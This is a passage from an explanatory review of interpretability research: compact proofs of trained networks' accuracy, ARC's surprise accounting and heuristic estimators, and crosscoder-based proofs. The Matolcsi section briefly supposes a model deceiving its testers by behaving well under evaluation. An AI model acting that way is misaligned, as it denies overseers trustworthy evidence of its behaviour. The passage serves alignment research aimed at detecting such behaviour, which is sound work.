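
summed over all pairs, where R is the matrix for the rearrangement x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the inverses of x and y.

If z is the right answer, xy, then x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity and R leaves every point where it is. Pairs in which b and b′ are the same point drop out because the ReLU term is zero. For two different points, b · b′ is negative, so the minus sign in front makes the score positive. For a wrong answer, R moves some of the points onto others. Then b · R b′ can reach its maximum for two different points, which lowers the answer's score. Wu and colleagues prove that with these five points no answer can score higher than the right one. A trained network usually contains several such circuits, based on different sets of points, and adds up their scores.

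The proof uses the fact that the formula depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs.

### What the explanations could certify

The computation C for the new explanation takes the network's weights and a list of labels, which assign each neuron to a representation (a system of matrices like the one above) and a pair of points. An automated procedure finds the labels, and its running time doesn't count. From the weights and labels, C builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. One run of this network gives the right answer's lead over the other answers. For each pair of inputs, C then calculates how far the actual network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If this difference is smaller than the lead, the actual network must be right on that pair of inputs.

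Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and obtained these average guarantees:

| Proof | Average guarantee | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | the cube of the group's size |
| New explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | the square |
| New explanation, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | the square |
| Coset explanation | 0% | the square |

The new proof takes 0.75 seconds on average, and brute force takes 2.20 seconds. In 0.75 seconds, brute force could check about 34% of the inputs and guarantee that level of accuracy. The new proof therefore guarantees a much higher accuracy than brute force could in the same time for networks that fit the explanation, but it gives no useful guarantee for the others.

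The guarantee is at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half of them, with few in between. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found 45 networks that depart from the explanation. In some, the direction a varies from neuron to neuron, and in others, the neurons for some pairs of points are missing. Networks in which a varies tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training settled on a worse solution. The researchers noticed all this only after their proofs failed, and they count it in favour of the method. They had less success with two other groups. The explanation fits 52% of the networks trained on S₄ and only 22% of those trained on A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements.

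The coset explanation gave 0% for every network. To test it, Wu and colleagues averaged each neuron's weights over its cosets and assumed the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify. The explanation doesn't cover bias terms, so they also tested networks trained without them, with the same result. They wrote no separate proof for the matrix explanation, which doesn't specify what the ReLU neurons do.

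More conventional tests had not exposed the weakness of the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported it by intervening in a network, for example by swapping the weights for the two inputs or replacing ReLU with the absolute value. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. The group of integers under this operation has no useful cosets because 53 is prime, so the explanation cannot be true of these networks. Yet the interventions affected performance in the same way as in S₅. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a network uses cosets, whereas a tight bound would have been strong evidence that the explanation accounts for the network's accuracy.

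This is the most direct evidence so far that compact proofs can be used to choose between rival explanations, but it isn't decisive. Wu and colleagues warn that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement, and some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset explanation may have been harsher than necessary. They were also proposing a rival explanation. The score of 0% doesn't rule out that a more skilful proof based on cosets would do better.

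In all 100 networks, the neurons have the properties that both earlier teams described. For a single neuron's response to one input, the new description is equivalent to the two older ones combined. It also covers how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how the neurons fit together. The more complete explanation therefore did better in the proofs, but the coset explanation is incomplete rather than false, and the 0% does not reflect the part it gets right.

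Evidence unrelated to proofs supports the same ranking. S₅ has two representations that use 4×4 matrices, but networks learn one much more often than the other. The matrix explanation doesn't account for this difference. According to the new explanation, the common representation needs only 5 points and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes a general framework for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability, credits compact proofs with optimising directly for both accuracy and simplicity. In the S₅ comparison, the computation for both proofs grows at the same rate, so simplicity played little part and only the bounds distinguished them. Wu and colleagues also adapted their proofs to the network's loss, which depends on how confident its answers are as well as whether they are correct, but they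 got no meaningful bounds even from the new explanation.

### Symmetry as the source of compression

Gross sees the same source of compression in both studies. In the group networks, a change of inputs only permutes the points. It changes which neuron does which job, but the sum over all pairs stays the same. The modular-addition networks have a similar symmetry, which becomes visible if one substitutes θ = φ + k(a+b)/2 in the integral. The curve repeats after a full circle, so this shift doesn't affect the area, and the integral becomes

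cos(k(a+b−c)) · ∫ ReLU[cos θ] · cos 2θ dθ.

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the factor in front. The remaining integral is 2/3, and the right answer gets the highest score as long as this number is positive. Checking that it is positive therefore replaces a separate check for each pair of inputs. The argument hardly depends on ReLU, since a different nonlinear function would mostly just change the number. Gross told Filan that this symmetry inspired the work on groups.

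Filan objected that symmetry is unsurprising in a network that multiplies group elements, since group theory is the mathematical study of symmetry, and that predicting text doesn't look like a symmetric task. Gross replied that his notion of symmetry includes differences between inputs that are irrelevant to the network in the same way across many inputs, not just rotations and reflections. A proof can treat all of those inputs as one case. He expects language models to treat synonyms this way, or a word with and without a capital letter.

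Any network that generalises may plausibly have regularities of this kind. But synonyms, for example, are only roughly interchangeable, and no theorem lists them in advance the way group theory lists rearrangements. Modular addition and group multiplication are close to the best case for this approach, yet it gave no useful bound for about half of the S₅ networks.

### The gap between idealised and actual weights

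Only the idealised network has the exact symmetry. A trained network's weights deviate slightly from it, and a proof has to show that these deviations don't change the answers. Gross therefore distinguishes between explaining how a network could compute the answer and explaining why this particular network comes close enough to doing so.

Most of the computation in the S₅ proof goes into bounding the gap between the idealised network and the actual one. The idealised network needs only a single run, while the bound needs a calculation for each of the 14,400 pairs of inputs. Gross told Filan that showing that the explanation matches the network is also the main bottleneck in the modular-addition work. Filan, who had managed Wu's research on the project, remembered much of the effort as tedious work on matrix products and error terms.

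The gap also determined the result for the coset explanation. Its idealised networks gave the right answer a positive lead, but the upper bound on their distance from the actual networks was far larger than that lead. A low guarantee can therefore arise because the explanation misses part of the mechanism, or because the proof has no way to bound, with little compute, small leftover terms that are harmless in practice (structureless noise), and the score alone doesn't show which is the cause.

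Gross is somewhat encouraged that the methods for bounding these errors carried over unchanged from the four-number networks to both later studies. The methods apply wherever a network multiplies matrices and picks the highest logit. If they continue to carry over, researchers would need a new idea for each mechanism but could reuse the rest of the proof.

So far, people have had to find each mechanism and write each proof themselves. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour-intensive and see no practical use for it without automated tools. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. It suggests basing proofs on a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's internal activity with one set of features shared across its layers.

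## Can an explanation that is not a proof be scored in bits?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, supported the research on compact proofs but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. Jacob Hilton (2024) gave ARC's reasons in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A proof has to bound the effect of every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to allow for its worst case. Suppose a hundred error terms of size 1 have unrelated signs. Their sum is typically about 10 away from zero, but a proof that establishes nothing about the signs has to allow for a sum of 100.

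Proving that something has no structure is often very hard. Each digit from 0 to 9 seems to make up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, but nobody has proved it. Hilton gives other examples, such as the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs, and the way a gas spreads through a room in a formal model. In each case, we can argue informally but convincingly by treating the unknown details as random and working out what to expect.

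Gross and colleagues take difficulty in proving something about a network as a sign of difficulty in understanding it. The mean+diff trick fits this view, because it tightened the bound by using a pattern that the simpler proof had not used. But if the leftover terms have no pattern, even someone who knows everything about the network can't shorten the proof. ARC's objection is about this case. A loose bound doesn't show whether the researcher missed a pattern or there was none to find, so it can't settle the disagreement.

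### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

ARC's alternative to a proof is the heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate of a quantity, assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The estimate changes when someone points out more.

ARC's *Research update* on heuristic estimators illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, which gives a total of 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, so the estimate rises to 90.5. For √102 the digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is exact.

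A heuristic estimator is the procedure that turns such arguments into an estimate. Like a proof checker, it uses only the arguments it is given. ARC also wants it to respect proofs, meaning that if an argument proves that a quantity lies between two limits, the estimate should too. It is an open question whether any efficient procedure can do all this for mathematical quantities in general. ARC tried to formalise the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, but ran into obstacles even with small sets of simple arguments.

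Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. In an image network, the weights between an early neuron that responds to curves and a later neuron may suggest that the later one detects curves because the early one does. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that another neuron cancels the early one's effect. Researchers normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

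Such assumptions can go badly wrong, as an example by Mark Xu shows in Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025). The task is to estimate the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the cells, and a random row is valid with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.09%. The same is true of columns and boxes. If all 27 conditions were independent, the number of valid grids would be

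9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 0.00003.

A much better estimate starts with the (9!)⁹ grids in which every box is valid. The three cells that a row shares with a box then always differ, which raises the chance that a row is valid to about 0.28%. Treating the 18 rows and columns as independent gives about 15,000 grids. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so this estimate is still too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, but nothing in the calculation shows that.

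A heuristic explanation that misses some structure can give an estimate that is much too high or much too low, whereas the bound from a compact proof can be off in only one direction.

Gabriel Wu's draft *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applies the heuristic approach to the four-number task. It estimates a network's soft accuracy, the average probability the network gives to the right answer, over inputs in which all the numbers differ. According to Hilton, the argument roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are. However, the estimates are not guarantees and could be too high.

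### Surprise accounting

A close estimate doesn't have to come from an explanation. One could run the network on a random sample of inputs and report the average. Hilton therefore proposes surprise accounting, a way to score how much a heuristic explanation explains. In information theory, an outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. One fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten in a row have 10 bits. The score is

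total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term covers the facts that must hold for the explanation to work and could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who has the explanation. These terms correspond to proof length and bound tightness, but they can be added because both are in bits. An extra bit of explanation is worthwhile if it removes more than one bit of the remaining surprise. The compact-proof method has no comparable rule for trading proof length against bound tightness.

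Hilton's worked example is a circuit with eight TRUE or FALSE inputs. Each half of the circuit takes all eight inputs and combines them in pairs through seven AND or OR gates until one value remains, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the two values. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE. That is 1 bit of surprise per input, or 256 bits in total.

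A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs, this comes to 106.25 bits. The gate could have been an AND, so stating the explanation takes 1 bit, and the total is 107.25 bits.

The next explanation adds a pattern in the NOT gates, which appears when each wire in one half is compared with the wire in the same position in the other half. In each of the eight pairs of wires that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. The first gates in the two halves therefore receive opposite values, a correlation of −1. If two corresponding gates are different types, their outputs are also opposite, but if they are the same type, the correlation disappears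 on average. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, so both cases are equally likely and the correlation halves with each layer, to −0.125 at the final gate.

The final gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE. With this correlation, the probability of that is 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE is 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. The explanation now takes 16 bits, 1 for the final gate and 15 for the pairs of wires, so the total is 107.17 bits.

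The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so one half always outputs the opposite of the other. One of the two outputs must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total (bits) |
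|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, since the argument holds for every input without running any of them. The second explanation, that the final gate is an OR, is not a proof because it doesn't guarantee a TRUE output for even one input. It still removes almost 149 bits under surprise accounting.

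The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and removes about 15.1 bits of surprise, so it barely improves the total, but the final explanation depends on it. This could be a problem for automated search. ARC hopes to give explanations adjustable parameters and reduce total surprise with gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. In this circuit, such a search would gain almost nothing from finding the pattern of NOT gates until it also found the pattern in the other gates.

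Hilton can be fairly sure that no better explanation exists because he built the circuit. He chose one half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the two with an OR gate. In general, he suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The best explanation doesn't have to be a proof. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, he would expect no explanation to be better than treating the output as random.

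The score also applies to a network that has memorised facts. A lookup table that lists every input and output could explain its behaviour. For the Boolean circuit, such a table leaves no surprise, but its 256 entries take 1 bit each. The total is again 256 bits, because the table only moves the surprise from the second term to the first. If a network generalises, an explanation of how it does so may have a lower total. If no explanation has a lower total, Hilton considers the table good enough. The compact-proof method treats a proof that lists every case as the baseline without understanding, but under this score a list of cases can be a complete explanation of a network that memorised them.

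### Where the bit costs come from

The final OR gate counts as 1 bit because Hilton assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate. He told a reader that his example relies on a reference class, a set of circuits the actual one might have been. In this class, each gate is randomly an AND or an OR, and each wire into a gate has a NOT gate with probability one half. Hilton called these choices somewhat arbitrary and said that they are an obstacle to formalising surprise accounting. He and his colleagues were preparing a paper on the problem but had not solved it.

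The choice of reference class can change how explanations rank. Suppose that three quarters of the wires in the reference class, rather than half, have a NOT gate. Two corresponding wires then match with probability 0.625 and differ with probability 0.375, so the seven matching pairs and eight differing pairs contribute about 16.1 bits instead of 15. The total for the explanation with the NOT gates rises from 107.17 to 108.2 bits, which makes it worse than the explanation with only the final OR gate. The total for the full explanation rises to 24.1 bits, which is still far lower than the other two. Large differences in total surprise can therefore persist when the reference class changes, but small ones mean little because the change can reverse them.

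The same reader pointed out that a description also has to specify which gate it describes. The circuit has 15 AND and OR gates, so specifying one takes up to log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, which Hilton doesn't count. These difficulties resemble the dependence of Kolmogorov complexity on the programming language, where changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant. But Hilton also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use subjective ones with no precise probabilities behind them, and no comparable theorem covers those.

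Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which also adds two quantities measured in bits, but the two methods have different purposes. MDL is used to choose a hypothesis for a set of data. If the data are the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, MDL would choose something like "always output TRUE", which takes very few bits to state but does not explain why a circuit with so many gates behaves that way. In surprise accounting, the circuit is fixed and the goal is to find facts about its structure that make its behaviour unsurprising.

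Hilton also compares the score with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models of a dataset. In bits, half the BIC is

(k/2) · log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the probability that the model gives the data at its best parameter values. The second term is again the remaining surprise. The first charges the same amount for every parameter, whatever its value. With 256 data points this is 4 bits. Surprise accounting charges for how unlikely each fact is, so a choice between two equally likely gates costs 1 bit, and a near-exact match between two weights can cost many more. Like MDL, the BIC also selects a model for data, while surprise accounting explains a model that somebody already has.

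### Scores for trained networks

Hilton designed the Boolean circuit himself. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies the score to recurrent neural networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read the sequence one number at a time and update a set of hidden values at each step.

The smallest network has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets about 1 input in 13,000 wrong. Its answer depends on which of two logits is larger. The difference between them is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the network is right as long as a particular coefficient is larger than the other. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so the coefficients there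 have to be almost equal.

ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- The signs of the 10 weights and the sizes of 4 of them, above or below 1, cost 14 bits.
- The larger coefficient in each of the four regions costs 4 bits.
- In the other two regions, the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, which costs 11 bits per region, or 22 bits.

Almost no surprise remains once these facts are known, because they predict an error rate very close to the measured one. The total is therefore about 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement, since ARC didn't measure the optimisation separately, and the number of bits needed to store the weights gives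 only an upper limit on it.

Checking the regions one by one stops working for deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The explanation would soon take more bits than the weights. For a network with 32 weights, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure here.

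The method failed on a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and has an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and others track the maximum with a different number left out. From this, ARC could build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that reaches 99%, but it could not adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy. It could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design, and it could not explain how the approximation errors add up. Gross's distinction between explaining how a network could compute an answer and explaining why a particular network succeeds applies here too, even though ARC doesn't require a proof.

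### Competing with random sampling

ARC now puts less emphasis on bits. It still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but in practice it mostly asks how accurate an estimate is for a given amount of computation. It aims to beat random sampling, which requires no understanding.

Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this could be useful. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so observing one directly would take around 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results.

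Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. Neyman's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be at most about as long as the list of weights. Within that limit, a shorter explanation doesn't score better, and the explanation can be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

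As first stated, the principle had an obvious loophole, because the explanation could contain the right answer. Neyman closes it by giving the network a second input, called the context. The estimator has to do well on average over random contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it must derive its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs the estimator tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs and return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the network to output 1 on the others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

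Neyman outlines one approach that uses compression directly. It would replace a network's parameters with a shorter program that can quickly reconstruct them, then apply an estimator that works for anything incompressible. The hope is that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow further compression, but nobody has shown this.

ARC has had its clearest success with networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such a network without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates statistics called cumulants for each layer in turn. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian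 distribution. The method keeps cumulants up to some order and leaves out nearly all the rest, which amounts to assuming that the omitted ones contain no important structure.

For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a squared error of order ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small target error. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the new methods beat sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

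These networks have more than 300,000 weights, but the weights are random, so there is no learned mechanism to explain and the method needs no explanation as input. The result supports ARC's claim that assuming a lack of structure can give accurate estimates when there is none. The evidence is much weaker for trained networks. Neyman reported partial progress in 2025 on very wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. ARC says matching the performance of sampling on the 432-weight recurrent network would be a major research breakthrough.

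Results on language models are mixed. Gabriel Wu tested ways to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from small transformers. Methods that modelled the network's internal activity did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output and corrects for this afterwards, did better than both.

### Criticism of the search for explanations

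David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its programme. He explained why in a series of posts that ARC announced on its own site. His main concern is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words often occur together in its training data. The reasons they do are historical, so an explanation of the model should accept the pattern as a basic fact. But it shouldn't accept a model's good behaviour in tests as a basic fact, because the model might be deceiving its testers. Matolcsi knows of no rule that separates the two cases.

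He also worries that a search for better explanations could find connections that the network doesn't use. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that links them. An explanation that derives both from gravity would seem better by most standards, and might score better on a measure that rewards shorter explanations. Yet the search would be working out physics the model hasn't learned, which could take more compute than training. The Boolean circuit and the networks in AlgZoo avoid this problem because their tasks have exact mathematical definitions. One ARC researcher conceded in reply that any realistic application to alignment would have to handle facts learned from data, but thought this would be easier once ARC had a formal notion of explanation.

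ARC's programme rests on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's new executive director thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. The programme's most ambitious goals include explaining models trained on real-world data while keeping facts about the world separate from the model's own computation. He puts the chance of reaching these goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious programme works at close to zero.

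## Should one compress the network, its behaviour or its computation?

In Matolcsi's example, a theory of gravity would shorten the description of what the model has learned, but not of how the model works. It therefore matters what an explanation is supposed to shorten. Gross told Filan that a compact proof shortens the computational trace, the full record of the operations a network performs on a set of inputs. He distinguished this from finding the shortest description of the network itself.

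### Three ways to describe one network

If one of the four-number networks were right on every input, the word "max" would describe its behaviour completely without describing how it computes the maximum. The same word would also describe a network that compared the numbers in pairs, or a table that listed all 17 million answers.

One could instead describe the weights. At 32 bits each, the 8,300 weights take up about 33 kilobytes, and rounding them to 8 bits would cut that to a quarter. The training program and its random seed may be shorter still, since together they can regenerate every weight. None of these descriptions explains how the network finds the maximum, and with any of them, running the network on every input still takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

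Those operations make up the trace, and compressing it means leaving a proof checker fewer of them to go through. The cubic proof cuts them to about 2²⁵ by using facts about how the network works. Knowing that the answer should be the "max" doesn't reduce the number of operations, because the computation C still has to establish from the weights that the highest logit belongs to the largest number.

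### Causal scrubbing and the whole network

Before compact proofs, researchers had other ways to test explanations. In causal scrubbing, they state which parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour, randomise everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the explanation is faithful. Filan asked why this test wasn't enough to grade interpretability.

Gross answered that the whole network would count as an explanation of itself. If an explanation treats every part as important, nothing is randomised and the behaviour doesn't change. The compact-proof method avoids this by also penalising long proofs.

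Causal scrubbing could penalise long explanations by counting their nodes, but Gross saw two problems. If the nodes have to be the network's own parts, an explanation can't divide up the computation in a more natural way. If they can be anything, a single node could stand for "run the whole network", and one would need to measure the complexity inside each node. *Evaluating Explanations* raises the second objection to counting entities in general, because a very complicated object counts the same as a very simple one. It distinguishes this count from description length and Kolmogorov complexity, and warns that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently.

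Filan suggested measuring complexity by writing an account of what each part does, compressing it into a zip file, and counting the bits. Gross replied with the example of the perfect network, whose account compresses to "it computes max". He took this to show the difference between compressing a network and compressing its trace.

His example doesn't rule out every measure based on the network. One could require the compressed account to reproduce the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers, and "max" would then fail. But someone would still have to decide which steps it must reproduce. Measuring the trace avoids that decision, because it allows any way of dividing up the computation as long as the checker can verify the bound.

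Gross still thinks well of causal scrubbing. He expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look much like it. That version would add the computation needed to work out what the explanation predicts to the computation needed to establish that the network matches it. Filan pointed out that causal scrubbing had also been useful in practice, because researchers learned from it that some of their explanations held up less well than they had thought.

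Compact proofs are more pessimistic. Gross illustrated the difference with the example of how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes of growth, but a proof that the person will grow would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Most interpretability research spends little time on this second task.

### How a larger model can have a shorter trace

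Filan wasn't convinced that the distinction mattered much. The proofs for the four-number networks replace a large matrix with a rank-one matrix, which is also a smaller description of the network. Gross gave the sparse autoencoder as a counterexample, because it can be larger than the network it describes.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations of one layer, the vector of numbers the layer produces, as a combination of features. It has many more features than the vector has entries, but only a few are active on any input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. A crosscoder does the same for several layers at once, with one shared list of features.

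A layer that multiplies a vector of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix does a million multiplications for each input. A sparse replacement might have 16,000 features, each with one vector of 1,000 numbers for reading the input and another for writing the output. It would contain 32 million numbers, 32 times as many as the matrix. But if only 50 features are active on an input, and the proof already lists which ones and how strongly, calculating the output takes 50,000 multiplications. The replacement therefore makes the description of the layer 32 times longer, but the trace of its computation on that input 20 times shorter.

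The list takes up space in the proof, and the checker still has to confirm that the replacement matches the original layer, so the net saving would be smaller.

Some language models have a similar property by design. Gross mentioned DeepSeek-V3, which has between 600 and 700 billion parameters but uses only around 40 billion on each input. Even a brute-force proof about it should therefore be about as long as one about an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters.

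A sparse autoencoder for a single layer does little to shorten a proof about the whole network. It divides the inputs into cases for that layer but doesn't show what the other layers do. Gross said that much of the work on connecting features across layers doesn't help either, because it records which features influence which others without giving a way to calculate the result. He also advised against explaining a narrow behaviour on a small set of inputs, since running the network on those inputs may take no more computation than checking the explanation.

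### The cost of a proof based on a crosscoder

Gross aims for a proof whose length grows with the number of parameters plus the number of data points. The length of a brute-force proof grows with their product, because each data point passes through all the parameters. For a network with 67 million parameters and a dataset of a billion tokens, the product is about 7 × 10¹⁶ and the sum about 10⁹. Gross said the treatment of the MLP in the modular-addition networks roughly achieves this for that part of the network.

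He thought crosscoders came closer to it than almost any other method for language models. The proof he outlined to Filan begins with the dataset encoded as lists of active features. Producing this encoding means running the model on everything, but that belongs to the search for the proof. The checker then does the following:

- It decodes the features at the last layer and calculates the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
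- It decodes them at the first layer and measures how far they are from the actual inputs.
- It bounds how much this error can grow on the way through the network.

If the checker bounded the error separately for every data point, it would save no work. Gross therefore assumes that features hardly interact, so that the network's response to several features is close to the sum of its responses to each one. The checker can then go through the features instead of the data points. It examines every pair of features to find out how badly the assumption fails.

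With T tokens of data, n features and a forward pass (one run of the network on one token) that takes F operations, brute force takes T·F operations. The crosscoder proof takes roughly

T·u + n²·F,

where u is the cost of decoding one token at the last layer and converting the result into a prediction. The features don't have to be checked in pairs. One could treat each feature as an error term for all the others, but with 100 features active at once, each would come with 99 errors of full size. Pairs allow the checker to pick out the strongest feature at each point in the network and measure how much the others disturb it. If three features interact somewhere, the proof can examine triples there, at a further cost in length.

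Whether this is shorter than brute force depends on the number of features and the size of the dataset. A crosscoder with 1,536 features has about 2.4 million pairs, counting each in both orders, so the second term is small compared with a billion forward passes. With a million features, the second term alone is a trillion forward passes, so brute force takes less computation for any dataset of under a trillion tokens.

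The first term can be large too. In a four-layer language model with vectors of length 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the last step takes nearly 39 million multiplications per token, while the matrices in the four layers have only about 28 million weights. The crosscoder proof would need more than half as much computation as brute force. The saving would be greater for a deep model, where the last step is a smaller part of the work. Gross hadn't worked out the comparison by the March 2025 interview. He said the crosscoder might save nothing over brute force, which would be slightly embarrassing.

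### What the crosscoder proofs have achieved

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, whose authors include Gross, carries out the plan in more detail. The proof passes an error bound from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K · (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l.

K limits how much a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 10 at each layer, each layer adds an error of 0.1, and there is no error at the start, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.1 after two, 11.1 after three and 111.1 after four. The actual errors may stay small, but the proof has to allow for each layer magnifying them as much as it can.

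For MLP layers, the paper works out how much of the new error comes from interactions between features. At each neuron, it keeps the feature with the largest effect on the neuron's input and counts the others as errors. If three features change the input by 5, −2 and 1, for example, the proof keeps the 5. The true input is 4, so with ReLU, the neuron's output is off by only 1, but the proof ignores the cancellation and allows for an error of 2 + 1 = 3. It multiplies this by the size of the neuron's output weights to bound the effect on the rest of the network.

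In this example, the dominant feature accounts for 5/8 of the total, or about 63%. In ordinary crosscoders trained on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, its share averaged only 30%. The proof's bound was vacuous for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer.

Adding a penalty for interactions to the crosscoder's training raised the dominant feature's share to 60%, with essentially no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activations. Raising the share to 92% increased the reconstruction error by 25%.

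They also tested how much of the model's performance depends on the dominant features by removing all but those features in the middle layer, at each neuron and for each token. This kept 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers with an ordinary crosscoder, and 63% with a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty made the full reconstruction worse, and at one setting the reconstruction recovered only half as much performance as it did without the penalty.

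The penalty changes the crosscoder but not the language model. It therefore finds a description whose features interact less, which should be easier to verify, but the errors can still grow between layers. Gross had expected vacuous bounds unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points, and he was more interested in using the error terms to find where features interact. The 2026 paper likewise presents the measure of interaction as its main contribution. It shows that a single procedure could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof, but not yet that such a proof can give a useful guarantee for even a small language model.

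### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

Training for crosscoders and sparse autoencoders normally balances reconstruction error against the number of active features. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed replacing that count with a description length. They treated an autoencoder as a code for sending a layer's activations from one person to another.

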